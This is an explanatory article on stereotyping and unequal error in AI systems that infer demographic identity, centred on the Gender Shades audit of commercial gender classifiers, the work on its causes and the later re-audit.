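# Stereotyping in AI Systems That Infer Demographic or Cultural Identity

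## What does it mean for an AI system to infer a person's identity?

An AI system infers a person's identity when it guesses a group membership or personal trait that the person has not stated. The input may be a face, a name, a voice, a piece of writing or a record of behaviour. The output is usually a category, such as female, in her thirties, South Asian or gay. Shops use such guesses to learn what sort of customer walks in, some employers run facial analysis on videos of job candidates, and some chatbots adapt their answers to the group a user seems to belong to. Critics often accuse these systems of stereotyping, but the word covers several different faults, and evidence of one is often not evidence of another.

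Two studies from 2018 shaped the debate. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians from Africa and Europe. All three did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 20.8% to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% on lighter-skinned men. *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (Wang and Kosinski, 2018) described a classifier that, given five photographs each of a gay and a heterosexual man, identified the gay man about 91% of the time. Wang and Kosinski presented the work as a warning about privacy, but critics said it presented an old stereotype as biology.

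### From a photograph to a label

People tend to use "facial recognition" for three different tasks, which *Facial Recognition Technologies* (Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes. Face detection determines whether an image contains a face, and where. Face recognition determines whose face it is, either by checking one person against a stored picture, as when unlocking a phone, or by searching a gallery of many people. Facial analysis assigns an attribute such as gender, age or expression, and it can do so for a stranger. NIST, the US standards agency that tests such software, has divided its programme in much the same way, with one set of tests for recognition and another for analysis (NIST, *Face Technology Evaluations*).

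A facial analysis system has to detect a face before it can infer anything from it, and detection can fail more often for some people than for others. Buolamwini ran her own picture through four facial analysis demonstrations before starting the audit. Two found no face and the other two got her gender wrong, according to MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project page.

After the detector finds and crops a face, a gender classifier typically uses a neural network to turn the pixels into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Training adjusts the network until the list as a whole is useful, so a single number need not correspond to anything a person could name, such as the width of a jaw. A last stage, often little more than a weighted sum, converts the embedding into a score between 0 and 1. Faces that score above a threshold chosen by the developer get one label ("female",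 say), and those below it get the other.

Customers may see only the final result of this process. When Buolamwini and Gebru ran their tests in 2017, Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label, while IBM also returned a confidence score. None of the three let customers change the threshold. Buolamwini and Gebru objected to this because the threshold determines how many errors of each type affect each group. Customers who cannot change it are accepting someone else's trade-off between those errors, probably without knowing it.

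An embedding, or list of numbers, made for one purpose can also serve another. Developers normally build recognition and analysis systems separately, and NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation Age Estimation* document notes that recognition networks differ from age estimators in architecture and training objectives. But Kosinski and Wang's *Author Note* to the orientation study describes how they took the output of existing recognition software, meant only for matching one picture of a person to another, and found that the numbers differed predictably between gay and straight people. If that holds in general, anyone with a recognition database already has data that could be used to guess traits nobody collected. Whether the numbers captured facial structure or something more like grooming and camera angle is a separate dispute.

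Developers train and test a classifier against ground truth, the labels they treat as correct. For the parliamentarians, annotators worked from names, gendered titles, prefixes such as Mr or Ms, and the photograph itself, so the label records the gender that other people perceived. In the orientation study, the labels came from what users of a dating website had reported about themselves. Scheuerman and Wade, who examined the databases behind facial analysis, argue that their makers present race and gender labels as "insignificant, indisputable, and apolitical", although both have a long and contested history. Accuracy therefore means agreement with the labeller, and a classifier could score perfectly while misjudging every person whose gender differs from what annotators saw.

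Systems turn other inputs into scores and then labels in the same way. The simplest name-based tools look up a first name in a register and return the sex of most people who have it. Voice systems turn a recording into an embedding that reflects pitch and accent, among other features, and language models can pick up hints of age, region or schooling from vocabulary and spelling. Systems can also infer traits from behaviour. According to Kosinski and Wang, Kosinski warned in 2013 that Facebook "Likes", which were public by default at the time, could reveal intimate traits. Few people would guess what their Likes reveal, though they may suspect that a photograph shows their age.

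### Precision, recall, base rate and AUC

The reliability of such a guess depends heavily on how common the group is, as a small invented example shows. Two people out of ten belong to a group. A classifier gives the two members scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and the eight non-members 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

With a threshold of 0.55, three people get the label: both members of the group and the non-member who scored 0.7. Precision is the share of labelled people who belong to the group, which here is two in three. Recall is the share of the group that gets the label, which here is two in two. With a threshold of 0.8, only one person gets the label, and that person is a member, so precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 50%. Moving the threshold usually improves one measure and worsens the other.

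AUC (short for "area under the curve") does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores above a randomly chosen non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5. The example has sixteen such pairs, and the classifier orders all of them correctly except the member at 0.6 and the non-member at 0.7. The AUC is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94.

The base rate, the share of the population that belongs to the group, changes if there are still two members but now eighty non-members, with the same spread of scores as before.

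| Population | Threshold | People labelled | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 members, 8 others | 0.8 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 0.94 |
| 2 members, 8 others | 0.55 | 3 | 67% | 100% | 0.94 |
| 2 members, 80 others | 0.55 | 12 | 17% | 100% | 0.94 |

The classifier is no better or worse than before, and its AUC is the same, but ten of the twelve people it labels are now outsiders. Accuracy is even less helpful, because the classifier is right about 72 of the 82 people, while a rule that labelled nobody would be right about 80. So a classifier can have a high AUC for a rare trait even when most of its labels are wrong, and if the label amounts to an accusation, most of the accusations are false.

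The "error rate" in *Gender Shades* is one minus recall. For darker-skinned women, for example, it is the share whom a classifier labelled male. The paper calls the figure subtracted from one "positive predictive value", which usually means precision, but its numbers are consistent only if that figure is recall.

### Stereotyping, and where it gets in

Psychologists generally treat a stereotype as a belief about a group. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from prejudice, which is an attitude, and discrimination, which is behaviour. Stereotyping means judging or treating a particular person according to such a belief, without due regard to evidence about that person.

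The contrast behind this definition comes from Fiske and Neuberg (1990), in *A Continuum of Impression Formation, from Category-Based to Individuating Processes*. In their model, impressions fall along a continuum according to how much people use the other person's particular attributes. At the category-based end, a landlord meets an applicant aged about twenty, thinks "student", and expects noise and late rent. At the individuating end, the landlord reads references from two earlier landlords, looks at the bank statements, and treats age as one item among several. People categorize others quickly from visible features such as gender, age and ethnicity, and moving beyond those categories takes attention and motivation. The review chapter *Social categorization* (2024) still describes this model as influential.

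Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard objected in 1996 that Fiske and Neuberg's idea gives categories too much priority, and that people weigh evidence about the category and the individual at once. For software, the order of processing matters less than whether more evidence about the person would have changed the output. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach in applying Fiske and Neuberg's idea to language models. It counts a model as stereotyping when the model applies a group prototype to individuals regardless of the evidence about them, and it makes no claim about intent. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) includes neutral and flattering generalisations as stereotypes, such as the "model minority" myth. In its account, a stereotyping statement presents members of a group as similar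 to one another and different from outsiders, and treats the shared characteristic as a mark of a genuine member.

Ordinary stereotyping infers a person's traits from their group, as when someone assumes a woman will be gentle because she is a woman. A classifier instead infers the group from a person's features, and in that sense it does use individual evidence. But both inferences can rely on the same belief about the group. A system that treats short hair as a sign of a man has learned a generalisation about women, and it will apply that generalisation to a woman with short hair. Stereotypes can therefore enter in several ways, including through the category scheme, the cues, the distribution of errors, and the treatment that follows the label.

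Developers choose the categories before the system classifies any face. The three companies in *Gender Shades* offered only "male" and "female" and did not document whether they meant gender identity or biological sex. Using these two labels assumes that everyone fits one of them and that the face shows which, and more training data will not correct that assumption.

During training, the network learns to use whatever features separate the labels in its examples, without distinguishing anatomy, such as bone structure, from grooming, such as a beard. If most of the women in the training pictures wear make-up, the network learns to treat make-up as evidence of being a woman. This can work well on average, which makes it hard to notice.

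Errors reflect a stereotype when they fall on people who don't fit it, as when a classifier labels women with cropped hair as men but classifies other women correctly. Neither overall accuracy nor separate accuracy figures for men and women are enough to detect this pattern.

Finally, a system can stereotype people in how it treats them, even when it has labelled them correctly. A shop screen stereotypes the women it correctly identifies if it advertises perfume to every face it labels female. Zhong and colleagues study a version of this problem in which the model doesn't have to infer anything. It receives a short demographic profile of the user, and the concern is that it answers as a typical member of the group would. Better inference would not solve this problem and might make it worse, since the system would have more labels to act on.

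### Unequal error is a different thing

A system can fail one group more often without relying on a stereotype. If a camera underexposes dark skin and so gives the classifier less information, the classifier's errors will be unequal, and unjust if they have consequences, even if no belief about the group shaped the system. A classifier that treats make-up as evidence that someone is female relies on a stereotype, even if its error rates are identical for every skin type. Unequal errors and stereotyping may also occur together, but showing this requires evidence about the cues the system uses as well as its error counts.

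Researchers have not always distinguished skewed errors from stereotypes. Earlier work on object recognition treated a model as reproducing stereotypes partly because it wrongly added "spoon" to photographs of women and "keyboard" to photographs of men. Wang and colleagues asked 80 people in the United States about stereotypes attached to 80 everyday objects. Only 13 objects seemed stereotyped to more than half of the people asked about them. For example, 21 of 23 linked handbags with women, and 14 of 18 linked trucks with men. Nobody marked the spoon or the keyboard as stereotyped. Each object had between 11 and 30 judges, so the figure of 13 is rough, but the results still show that a model's errors can be skewed without matching a stereotype. Whether they match one depends on the society around the model, so researchers have to check.

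### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

A wrong or crude guess can also harm people in different ways. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) mainly distinguishes harms of allocation from harms of representation, following 2017 work by Solon Barocas and colleagues. A harm of allocation deprives members of a group of an opportunity or resource, such as a job, a loan or a flat. A harm of representation damages how people see a group, and so its standing. A common mild example is a search for "doctor" that returns mostly men. Representational harms often lead to allocational ones, as *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) notes, though they can also do damage on their own.

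Unequal performance alone doesn't fit neatly into either category, and Corvi and colleagues list it separately as a quality-of-service harm. The *Gender Shades* error rates are an example. They become a harm of allocation only when someone makes a service depend on the label. The 2023 paper suggests that computer vision seldom allocates anything, which seems too optimistic given that some employers were already analysing candidates' faces on video by 2020.

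Inferring a person's identity may itself harm them. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) lists two relevant representational harms, denying people the chance to identify themselves and reinforcing social categories so that they seem natural, and both can occur even when the system guesses correctly.

Representational harm is harder to measure than a refused loan, and the experimental evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see image search pages with different kinds of errors. Errors that reinforced a stereotype felt worse than neutral ones, more so to women than to men, but they barely changed participants' beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. Men tended to find it more harmful when the software detected cosmetics on a man than on a woman, so reported harm is an imperfect guide to which errors developers should fix first. The finding on beliefs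 covers only immediate effects, so it provides little evidence about the effects of seeing such pages for years. Earlier experiments cited in the paper did find that gender-skewed image results changed people's estimates of how many women work in an occupation and lowered their sense of belonging.

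## What did the Gender Shades audit measure and find?

Researchers already knew that gender classifiers made more mistakes on women than on men. Ngan and Grother (2015) tested nine algorithms for NIST in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Automated Gender Classification Algorithms* and found that accuracy was 1.8% to 12.5% lower on women's faces. They used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, but none of their ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. An earlier study had reported that ethnicity made no difference, but its only categories were "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian". Buolamwini and Gebru addressed this gap with an intersectional audit, which reports errors for combinations of groups, such as darker-skinned women, as well as for each group alone.

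In April and May 2017, Gender Shades audited gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and Face++ sold to developers. Microsoft and IBM were chosen for their large market share and public demonstrations. Face++ was added because face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries had tended to work best on their own populations, and the audit was meant to check whether gender classifiers did too. Everyone in the benchmark was a member of an African or European parliament, so the audit could test only part of that idea.

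### Skin type instead of race

Buolamwini and Gebru grouped people by skin type because they thought race labels were too unstable for testing software that works on images. People who identify as Black in the United States have a wide range of skin tones, so a benchmark of lighter-skinned Black Americans would reveal little about how well a system works for darker-skinned ones. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time. Buolamwini's 2017 master's thesis, from which the paper grew, gives the example of Sandra Laing, a South African woman with Afrikaner parents whom the apartheid government classified as "coloured" because of her hair and skin. They also chose skin type for a technical reason, which is that default camera settings tend to expose lighter skin better.

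Gender Shades labeled skin type using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify how skin reacts to the sun. It runs from type I, very pale skin that burns and never tans, to type VI, the darkest skin, which never burns. Thomas Fitzpatrick originally developed the scale in 1975–76 for people with "white skin", to set the dose of ultraviolet light in a treatment for psoriasis, according to Goon, Banfield and colleagues (2021) in *Skin cancers in skin types IV–VI*. Patients reported how red they were a day after their first sun exposure of the summer, and how tanned they were after a week. Types V and VI were added later, but before the scale was applied to photographs, and are based on pigmentation or ethnic origin instead of the reaction to sunlight, according to *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity*.

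Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that the scale is coarse for most of the world, since three of its six types can apply to people perceived as white. Three annotators, including the two of them, estimated the parliamentarians' skin types from portraits, because they could not ask the parliamentarians about sunburn or measure their skin with an instrument. A board-certified surgical dermatologist, Helen Raynham, provided the definitive labels. Buolamwini and Gebru then merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker", partly so that a label off by one type would usually leave a person in the correct group, except when the error was between types III and IV.

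Comparing the thesis's skin-type labels with the final ones gives some idea of how much the labels could vary. In the thesis, one annotator with no training in the scale counted 596 darker-skinned people, while the final labels gave 589. Some subgroups changed proportionally more. For example, the number of darker-skinned women in the three European parliaments fell from 15 to about 8. But the main results hardly changed. Microsoft's error rate on darker-skinned women was 19.6% with the thesis labels and 20.8% with the final ones, and the other two companies' rates moved by less than a percentage point. Few people were near the dividing line between lighter and darker skin, and the annotator labelled only 54 of the 1,270 as type IV.

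Whether the labels measured skin colour is more doubtful. In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, Howard, Sirotin and their colleagues (2021) compared Fitzpatrick types with readings from a device designed to measure human skin. Measured lightness changed relatively little between types, and the types tracked self-reported race more closely than lightness. They concluded that estimating skin type from uncontrolled pictures is not an appropriate way to measure skin tone. The official portraits used in the audit are more controlled than most pictures, but nobody had calibrated the cameras. It seems safest to read "darker" and "lighter" in the audit as how people looked to careful observers, whose judgments may partly reflect perceived ethnicity.

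### The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark

Buolamwini and Gebru needed faces they could publish, with roughly equal numbers of women and men and a wide range of skin types. They chose parliamentarians, who are public figures with known names and whose portraits appear on government websites under fairly open licences. They used the Inter-Parliamentary Union's rankings to find parliaments with many women. For darker skin, they chose Rwanda, which ranked first in the world with women in 61% of seats, and Senegal and South Africa, the next-highest African countries. For lighter skin, they chose Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all in the top ten.

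Gender Shades introduced the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which contains one portrait each of 1,270 people: 437 from South Africa, 349 from Sweden, 197 from Finland, 149 from Senegal, 75 from Rwanda and 63 from Iceland. It used countries near opposite ends of the skin type scale to make the division into lighter and darker skin clearer.

Gender Shades also labelled two existing benchmarks. IJB-A, which NIST released in 2015, contained images of 500 public figures, and its makers intended it to be geographically diverse. Adience, from 2014, was built for gender and age classification from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr, and it had usable pictures of 2,194 people.

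| Benchmark | People labelled | Lighter-skinned, total | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Parliaments | 1,270 | 53.6% | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |
| IJB-A | 500 | 79.6% | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 2,194 | 86.2% | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |

The 4.4% in IJB-A amounts to 22 women. Adience had slightly more women than men, so a developer who checked only for gender balance would have found no problem. The comparison is a little uneven because one author labelled both older sets alone, without the dermatologist, but the differences are probably too large to be explained by the labelling.

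### Error rates by subgroup

All three classifiers did worse on women than on men and worse on darker skin than on lighter skin, but averages by gender or skin tone alone hide most of the differences between groups. The table gives the percentage of each group that each classifier assigned to the wrong gender.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
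| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

IBM's classifier mislabelled about 94 of 271 darker-skinned women and about 1 of 385 lighter-skinned men. The error rate was well over a hundred times higher for the women, but one more mistake on a lighter-skinned man would halve that ratio. For Microsoft's classifier, which made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, the ratio is undefined. The gap in percentage points is a better guide, and for IBM it was 34.4 points. If the parliamentarians were a random sample, chance might move the error rate for darker-skinned women by about six points either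 way, far too little to close the gap.

Overall accuracy depends heavily on who is in the test set. IBM's classifier was about 88% accurate on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. With the same error rate for each subgroup, it would have been about 95% accurate on a set with IJB-A's mix of people, because that set has a smaller share of darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark but accounted for more than 60% of each classifier's errors.

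The subgroup figures also show that gender and skin type together raised error rates by more than the sum of their separate effects, which separate figures for each could not have shown. Face++ mislabelled 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, 6.0% of lighter-skinned women and 0.7% of darker-skinned men. If being a woman and having darker skin each added a fixed amount to the error rate, it would have mislabelled about 6% of darker-skinned women, but the actual rate was 34.5%. Testing Face++ only on men would therefore have missed its problem with darker skin. The same calculation predicts error rates for darker-skinned women of about 8% for Microsoft and 19% for IBM, and the actual rates were again far higher.

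IBM's confidence scores showed a similar pattern. They were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people of both genders, but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A careful customer might have used the lower scores to set aside doubtful cases.

The thesis also tested a fourth classifier, a freely available research model from the makers of Adience. With the earlier skin type labels, its error rates were 36.8% for darker-skinned women, 31.3% for lighter-skinned women, 27.3% for darker-skinned men and 0.3% for lighter-skinned men. Unlike the commercial products, it worked well only for lighter-skinned men, but its error rate was again highest for darker-skinned women.

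### The swapped columns

The precision and recall headings in the paper's results table appear to be swapped, which matters to anyone using more than the error rates. Readers can easily check this using Microsoft's figures and the thesis's count of 566 women and 704 men.

Microsoft's classifier had an error rate of 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men, so it labelled about 61 women male and about 18 men female. In total, it labelled about 523 people female, of whom about 505 were women.

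- Precision, the share of people labelled female who were women, is 505/523, or 96.6%.
- Recall, the share of women whom the classifier labelled female, is 505/566, or 89.2%.

For women, the paper prints 96.5% under "TPR" (true positive rate, or recall) and 89.3% under "PPV" (positive predictive value, or precision). Apart from rounding, the two numbers are correct but swapped, and so are the men's. In the text, however, Buolamwini and Gebru treat the "TPR" figures as precision. They take the high values for women to mean that a "female" label was more likely to be correct than a "male" one.

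The paper's false positive rates are also unusual. The standard rate for the label "female" would be the share of men who received it, 2.6% (18 of 704), but the paper reports 8.3%. That is close to the share of "male" labels given to women (61 of 747). Most readers would therefore misread the paper's statement that Face++ had a false positive rate more than 13 times higher for women than for men.

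None of this affects the error rates. The project's FAQ contains a different mistake. It describes some results as "only a little over 30 percent correct", but the figure in the thirties was the error rate, and the lowest accuracy for any of the four subgroups was about 65%.

Most of the errors were women labelled male. For Face++, the error rates imply about 120 women labelled male and about 5 men labelled female. A threshold that favoured "female" slightly more might have reduced errors on women while increasing errors on men. Face++ returned no confidence scores, so neither the auditors nor its customers could test this.

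### South Africa as a check on image quality

Differences in the photographs might have caused the gap. European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less varied poses than African ones, and those from Rwanda and Senegal varied most in pose and lighting. Every Rwandan and Senegalese parliamentarian had darker skin, while 97% of the European parliamentarians had lighter skin. The results for the whole benchmark could therefore look much the same if the classifiers' errors were due to resolution, pose or lighting rather than skin type.

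To separate the two explanations, Buolamwini and Gebru recalculated the error rates for South Africa alone. Its parliament had 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned members. Their portraits had the most consistent pose and lighting in the benchmark, and the resolution was comparable to that of the European pictures.

| South African members | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 23.8% | 36.0% | 33.1% |
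| Darker-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.5% | 5.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The gap remained about as large as before, and all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women. This subset had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the zeros in their row are imprecise. Still, if Microsoft's true error rate for them had been 23.8%, it would have had less than a one in a thousand chance of getting all 27 right.

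This is good evidence that differences between the parliaments' photographs do not explain the result. It is weaker evidence about exposure, because the same camera can underexpose a darker face but not a lighter one. But Microsoft's classifier made no errors on South Africa's roughly 190 darker-skinned men, whose portraits came from the same source as the women's. Poor exposure seems unlikely to be the full explanation, since it would have to affect the women's portraits but not the men's. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might be correlated with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were scarce in the training data, but it would take other experiments to settle this.

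### Limits of the audit

The benchmark separates skin type from ancestry less well than its labels suggest, because about 570 of its 589 darker-skinned people sat in African parliaments. The audit therefore found high error rates for darker-skinned African women in politics, and the rates may not be the same for women in India, Brazil or the United States. The thesis warns against assuming that classifiers will treat darker-skinned women from different populations alike.

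The gender labels record only whether annotators perceived a woman or a man, so the audit could not measure how the classifiers treated people who fit neither label.

The members of parliament had posed for their portraits, mostly facing the camera with a neutral expression or a smile. Buolamwini and Gebru called this an optimistic sample and expected more errors on everyday pictures, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The sample also did not include children or teenagers.

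The error rates also seem to exclude faces that the software failed to detect. In the thesis, Face++ had an error rate of 28.21% on Rwandan women, which is 11 out of 39. The benchmark contained 45 Rwandan women, so the software apparently found no face in six of the portraits. The published paper probably also excludes undetected faces, since some of its percentages do not correspond to a whole number of people in the full group. A missing result is also a failure for a customer, so the audit may understate how often the products failed, and may do so unevenly.

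The figures describe products from spring 2017. Buolamwini sent the results to all three companies that December. IBM replied that it was about to release a new version with different training data, Microsoft said it was investing in improvements, and Face++ had not answered by early February 2018. *Actionable Auditing*, a follow-up by Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, found that all three had released new versions within seven months of the audit, and that these made fewer errors on darker-skinned women.

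Rerunning the original test has become harder. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, no longer provides the portraits because European data protection law now covers many of them, according to its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. It announced the release of the classifiers' original responses instead. Outsiders could use those to check the arithmetic, but not to relabel the faces or run new software on the same set.

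Finally, the audit tested gender labelling, but many people have cited it as evidence about face recognition. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) says that media coverage generally ignored the difference between the two tasks. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) make the same complaint in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, NIST's large study of recognition software.

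Grother and colleagues found demographic gaps in recognition, some very large, but the pattern differed from the one in Gender Shades. With good-quality application photographs, the software most often confused different people when they came from West Africa, East Africa or East Asia, and it confused women more often than men. With American police mugshots, it failed to match two pictures of the same person least often for white and African American faces, and more often for Asian and American Indian faces. IBM's 34.7% error rate on darker-skinned women therefore doesn't show how often a police search would return the wrong woman.

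## Why did the classifiers fail on darker-skinned women, and have the gaps closed?

Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that the errors came from facial shapes and ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. These two causes are hard to separate using existing photographs, because people who differ in skin tone may also differ in hairstyle, make-up and bone structure. Separating them takes an experiment that changes one feature and keeps the rest the same.

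Two teams ran such experiments, and both had ties to companies with a stake in the answer. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues worked at IBM when they tested its classifier for *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018). Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues all listed Amazon Web Services as an affiliation on *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), and Amazon's classifier had done badly in a follow-up to Gender Shades. Both papers give enough detail for outsiders to check the reasoning.

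### Changing only the skin

Muthukumar and colleagues collected 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments and labelled them themselves. They found that lighter and darker skin in these portraits differed almost entirely in brightness, not hue. This let them lighten or darken the skin in a portrait without changing the person's features or hair. One method shifted the brightness of all the skin by a fixed amount. A slower method matched the skin's whole range of brightness to a target and produced more natural-looking results.

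IBM's classifier gave each face a score between 0 and 1 for being male, with 0.5 as the dividing line. When the team lightened the skin in images of darker-skinned women, 87% of the scores moved by no more than 0.1 with the simple method, and 77% with the more natural one. Darkening the skin of lighter-skinned women had even less effect. Few labels changed. Among 212 darker-skinned women, lightening corrected the label for 5 with the simple method and 9 with the natural one. Among 296 lighter-skinned women, darkening made the label wrong for none with the simple method and 2 with the natural one.

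Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect. This is right for most faces, but the classifier had mislabelled only about 33 to 37 of the darker-skinned women, depending on which of the paper's figures you use. Correcting 9 of those labels would remove about a quarter of the errors. The net effect may be smaller, since the paper doesn't count women whose labels became wrong after lightening. I think skin tone is a minor cause of the gap, though probably not a negligible one for this classifier.

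Recolouring is a poor test of camera exposure, because brightening a face cannot restore detail that an underexposed photograph has lost. Microsoft's next release provides better evidence. In August 2018 it mislabelled about 1.5% of the darker-skinned women in the original benchmark, down from 20.8% the year before. The portraits were the same, so they must have contained enough information for a better classifier, though poor exposure may still have made the task harder for the older classifier.

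### Hair length and make-up

Muthukumar and colleagues noticed that 29 of the 33 darker-skinned women whom IBM's classifier misclassified as men had short hair. They then sorted all the women by hair length and compared accuracy.

| Women | Short hair | Long hair |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned | 75% | 92% |
| Lighter-skinned | 90% | 99.5% |

Short hair was also more common among the darker-skinned women (72%) than among the lighter-skinned women (46%). Based on the accuracies in the table, if both groups had had the same mix of hair lengths as the lighter-skinned women, the gap would have shrunk by a little under a third, from about 15 percentage points to about 11. This estimate is rough because the published percentages don't quite reproduce the classifier's overall accuracy.

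The table's result also depends on what counts as short hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues, who assembled their own copy of the benchmark, reported that almost no lighter-skinned women in it had short hair, so the two teams must have defined the term very differently. If many of the lighter-skinned women classed as short-haired in the table had chin-length bobs, while the darker-skinned women had closely cropped hair, the table would understate the importance of hair.

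Muthukumar and colleagues cropped the portraits to exclude hair and trained new classifiers on facial features alone, but the gap remained. With features from IBM's software, accuracy was 66% for darker-skinned women and 81% for lighter-skinned women, compared with 92% and 97% for the men. A more modern network did better overall but still had a gap of at least 15 points between the two groups of women. The experiment shows that a gap can arise without hair. The team also concluded that hair length was not the driver, which seems too strong because the original classifier could have used hair.

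The classifiers may also have relied on make-up. Muthukumar and colleagues trained a separate network on 162,768 celebrity pictures, then searched each portrait for the smallest set of features that was enough to produce the same label. For women, these were mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks, and the lips looked pink or red. For men, they were the nose and forehead. The researchers suspected that the network had learned to use cosmetics as a cue, since celebrities tend to wear more of them in photographs. But the shape of lips and cheekbones also differs between populations, and this method can't separate the effect of lipstick from that of the lips themselves.

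### Experiments on synthetic faces

Balakrishnan and colleagues avoided some of these problems by generating faces of people who don't exist. They used StyleGAN2, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic portrait. Paid raters scored 5,000 generated faces for traits such as perceived gender, skin tone, hair length and age. The team used these scores to find which changes to the numbers altered each trait, then adjusted those changes to affect the other traits as little as possible.

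They then made 1,000 sets of eight faces. Each set covered every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance, with the rest of the face roughly constant. The generator did not always produce the intended face, so raters labelled every face again, and the team used their labels as ground truth. After discarding children, teenagers and faces that looked fake or ambiguous, the team had 5,335 images.

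The researchers trained two gender classifiers, one on celebrity pictures and one on FairFace, a more racially balanced dataset. On the parliamentarians, both did significantly worse on darker-skinned women, much as the commercial products had. On the synthetic faces, where hair length was no longer correlated with skin tone, there was no consistent difference between lighter and darker skin. The classifiers still made more errors on women with shorter hair than on women with longer hair. In a regression that included all the traits, facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age had significant effects, but the effect of skin tone was negligible.

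This is probably the best available evidence on the cause, although the generator introduced confounders. It tended to add earrings when it turned a darker-skinned man into a darker-skinned woman, and nobody had asked the raters about earrings. If the classifiers associated earrings with women, the added earrings would have hidden some errors on darker-skinned women. The generator also tended to give beards to men with longer hair, which may be why long hair did not seem to increase errors on men.

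The study is good evidence against skin colour as the main cause, but much weaker evidence against facial structure, partly because of how its faces were generated. The generator was trained mostly on pictures of white people, and such networks struggle to produce faces unlike those they have seen. The darker-skinned women it generated may therefore have lacked the range of facial shapes found in the parliaments of Rwanda and Senegal.

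A smaller test suggests that hair can matter more than make-up. In *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021), researchers edited individual portraits to see how a gender classifier trained on FairFace responded. Adding make-up to one face barely changed the result, but shortening the hair produced a "male" label even with make-up on. The test covered only a few faces, but it showed the effect of these edits directly.

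### When long hair stands for "woman"

A classifier that treats long hair as a sign of a woman can do worse on darker-skinned women without responding to their skin. It will mislabel some short-haired women of every skin tone, and if short hair is more common in one group, it will make more errors on that group. Because such a rule can lead to mislabelling short-haired women but not short-haired men, it would also help to explain the South African results, in which Microsoft's classifier mislabelled nearly a quarter of the darker-skinned women and none of the darker-skinned men.

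Such errors reflect a stereotype and need a different remedy from errors due to poor exposure. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommended adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races to the training data, as well as more children and teenagers. Someone who saw only the Gender Shades error rates might instead add more darker-skinned women. The two remedies may overlap, since a representative set of African women would include many with short hair. But adding pictures of long-haired actresses with darker skin might do little to reduce the errors.

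### The re-audit and Amazon's objections

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos, a smaller company. The table gives each product's error rate for darker-skinned women and the gap between its highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Gap between groups, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
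| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 31.4 points |

All five classifiers still did worst on darker-skinned women and best on lighter-skinned men, but Microsoft and Face++ had nearly closed the gap. IBM and Microsoft both emphasised better training data when they announced their updates. This is consistent with the old data being at fault, but neither company published enough detail to separate the effect of the new data from that of other software changes.

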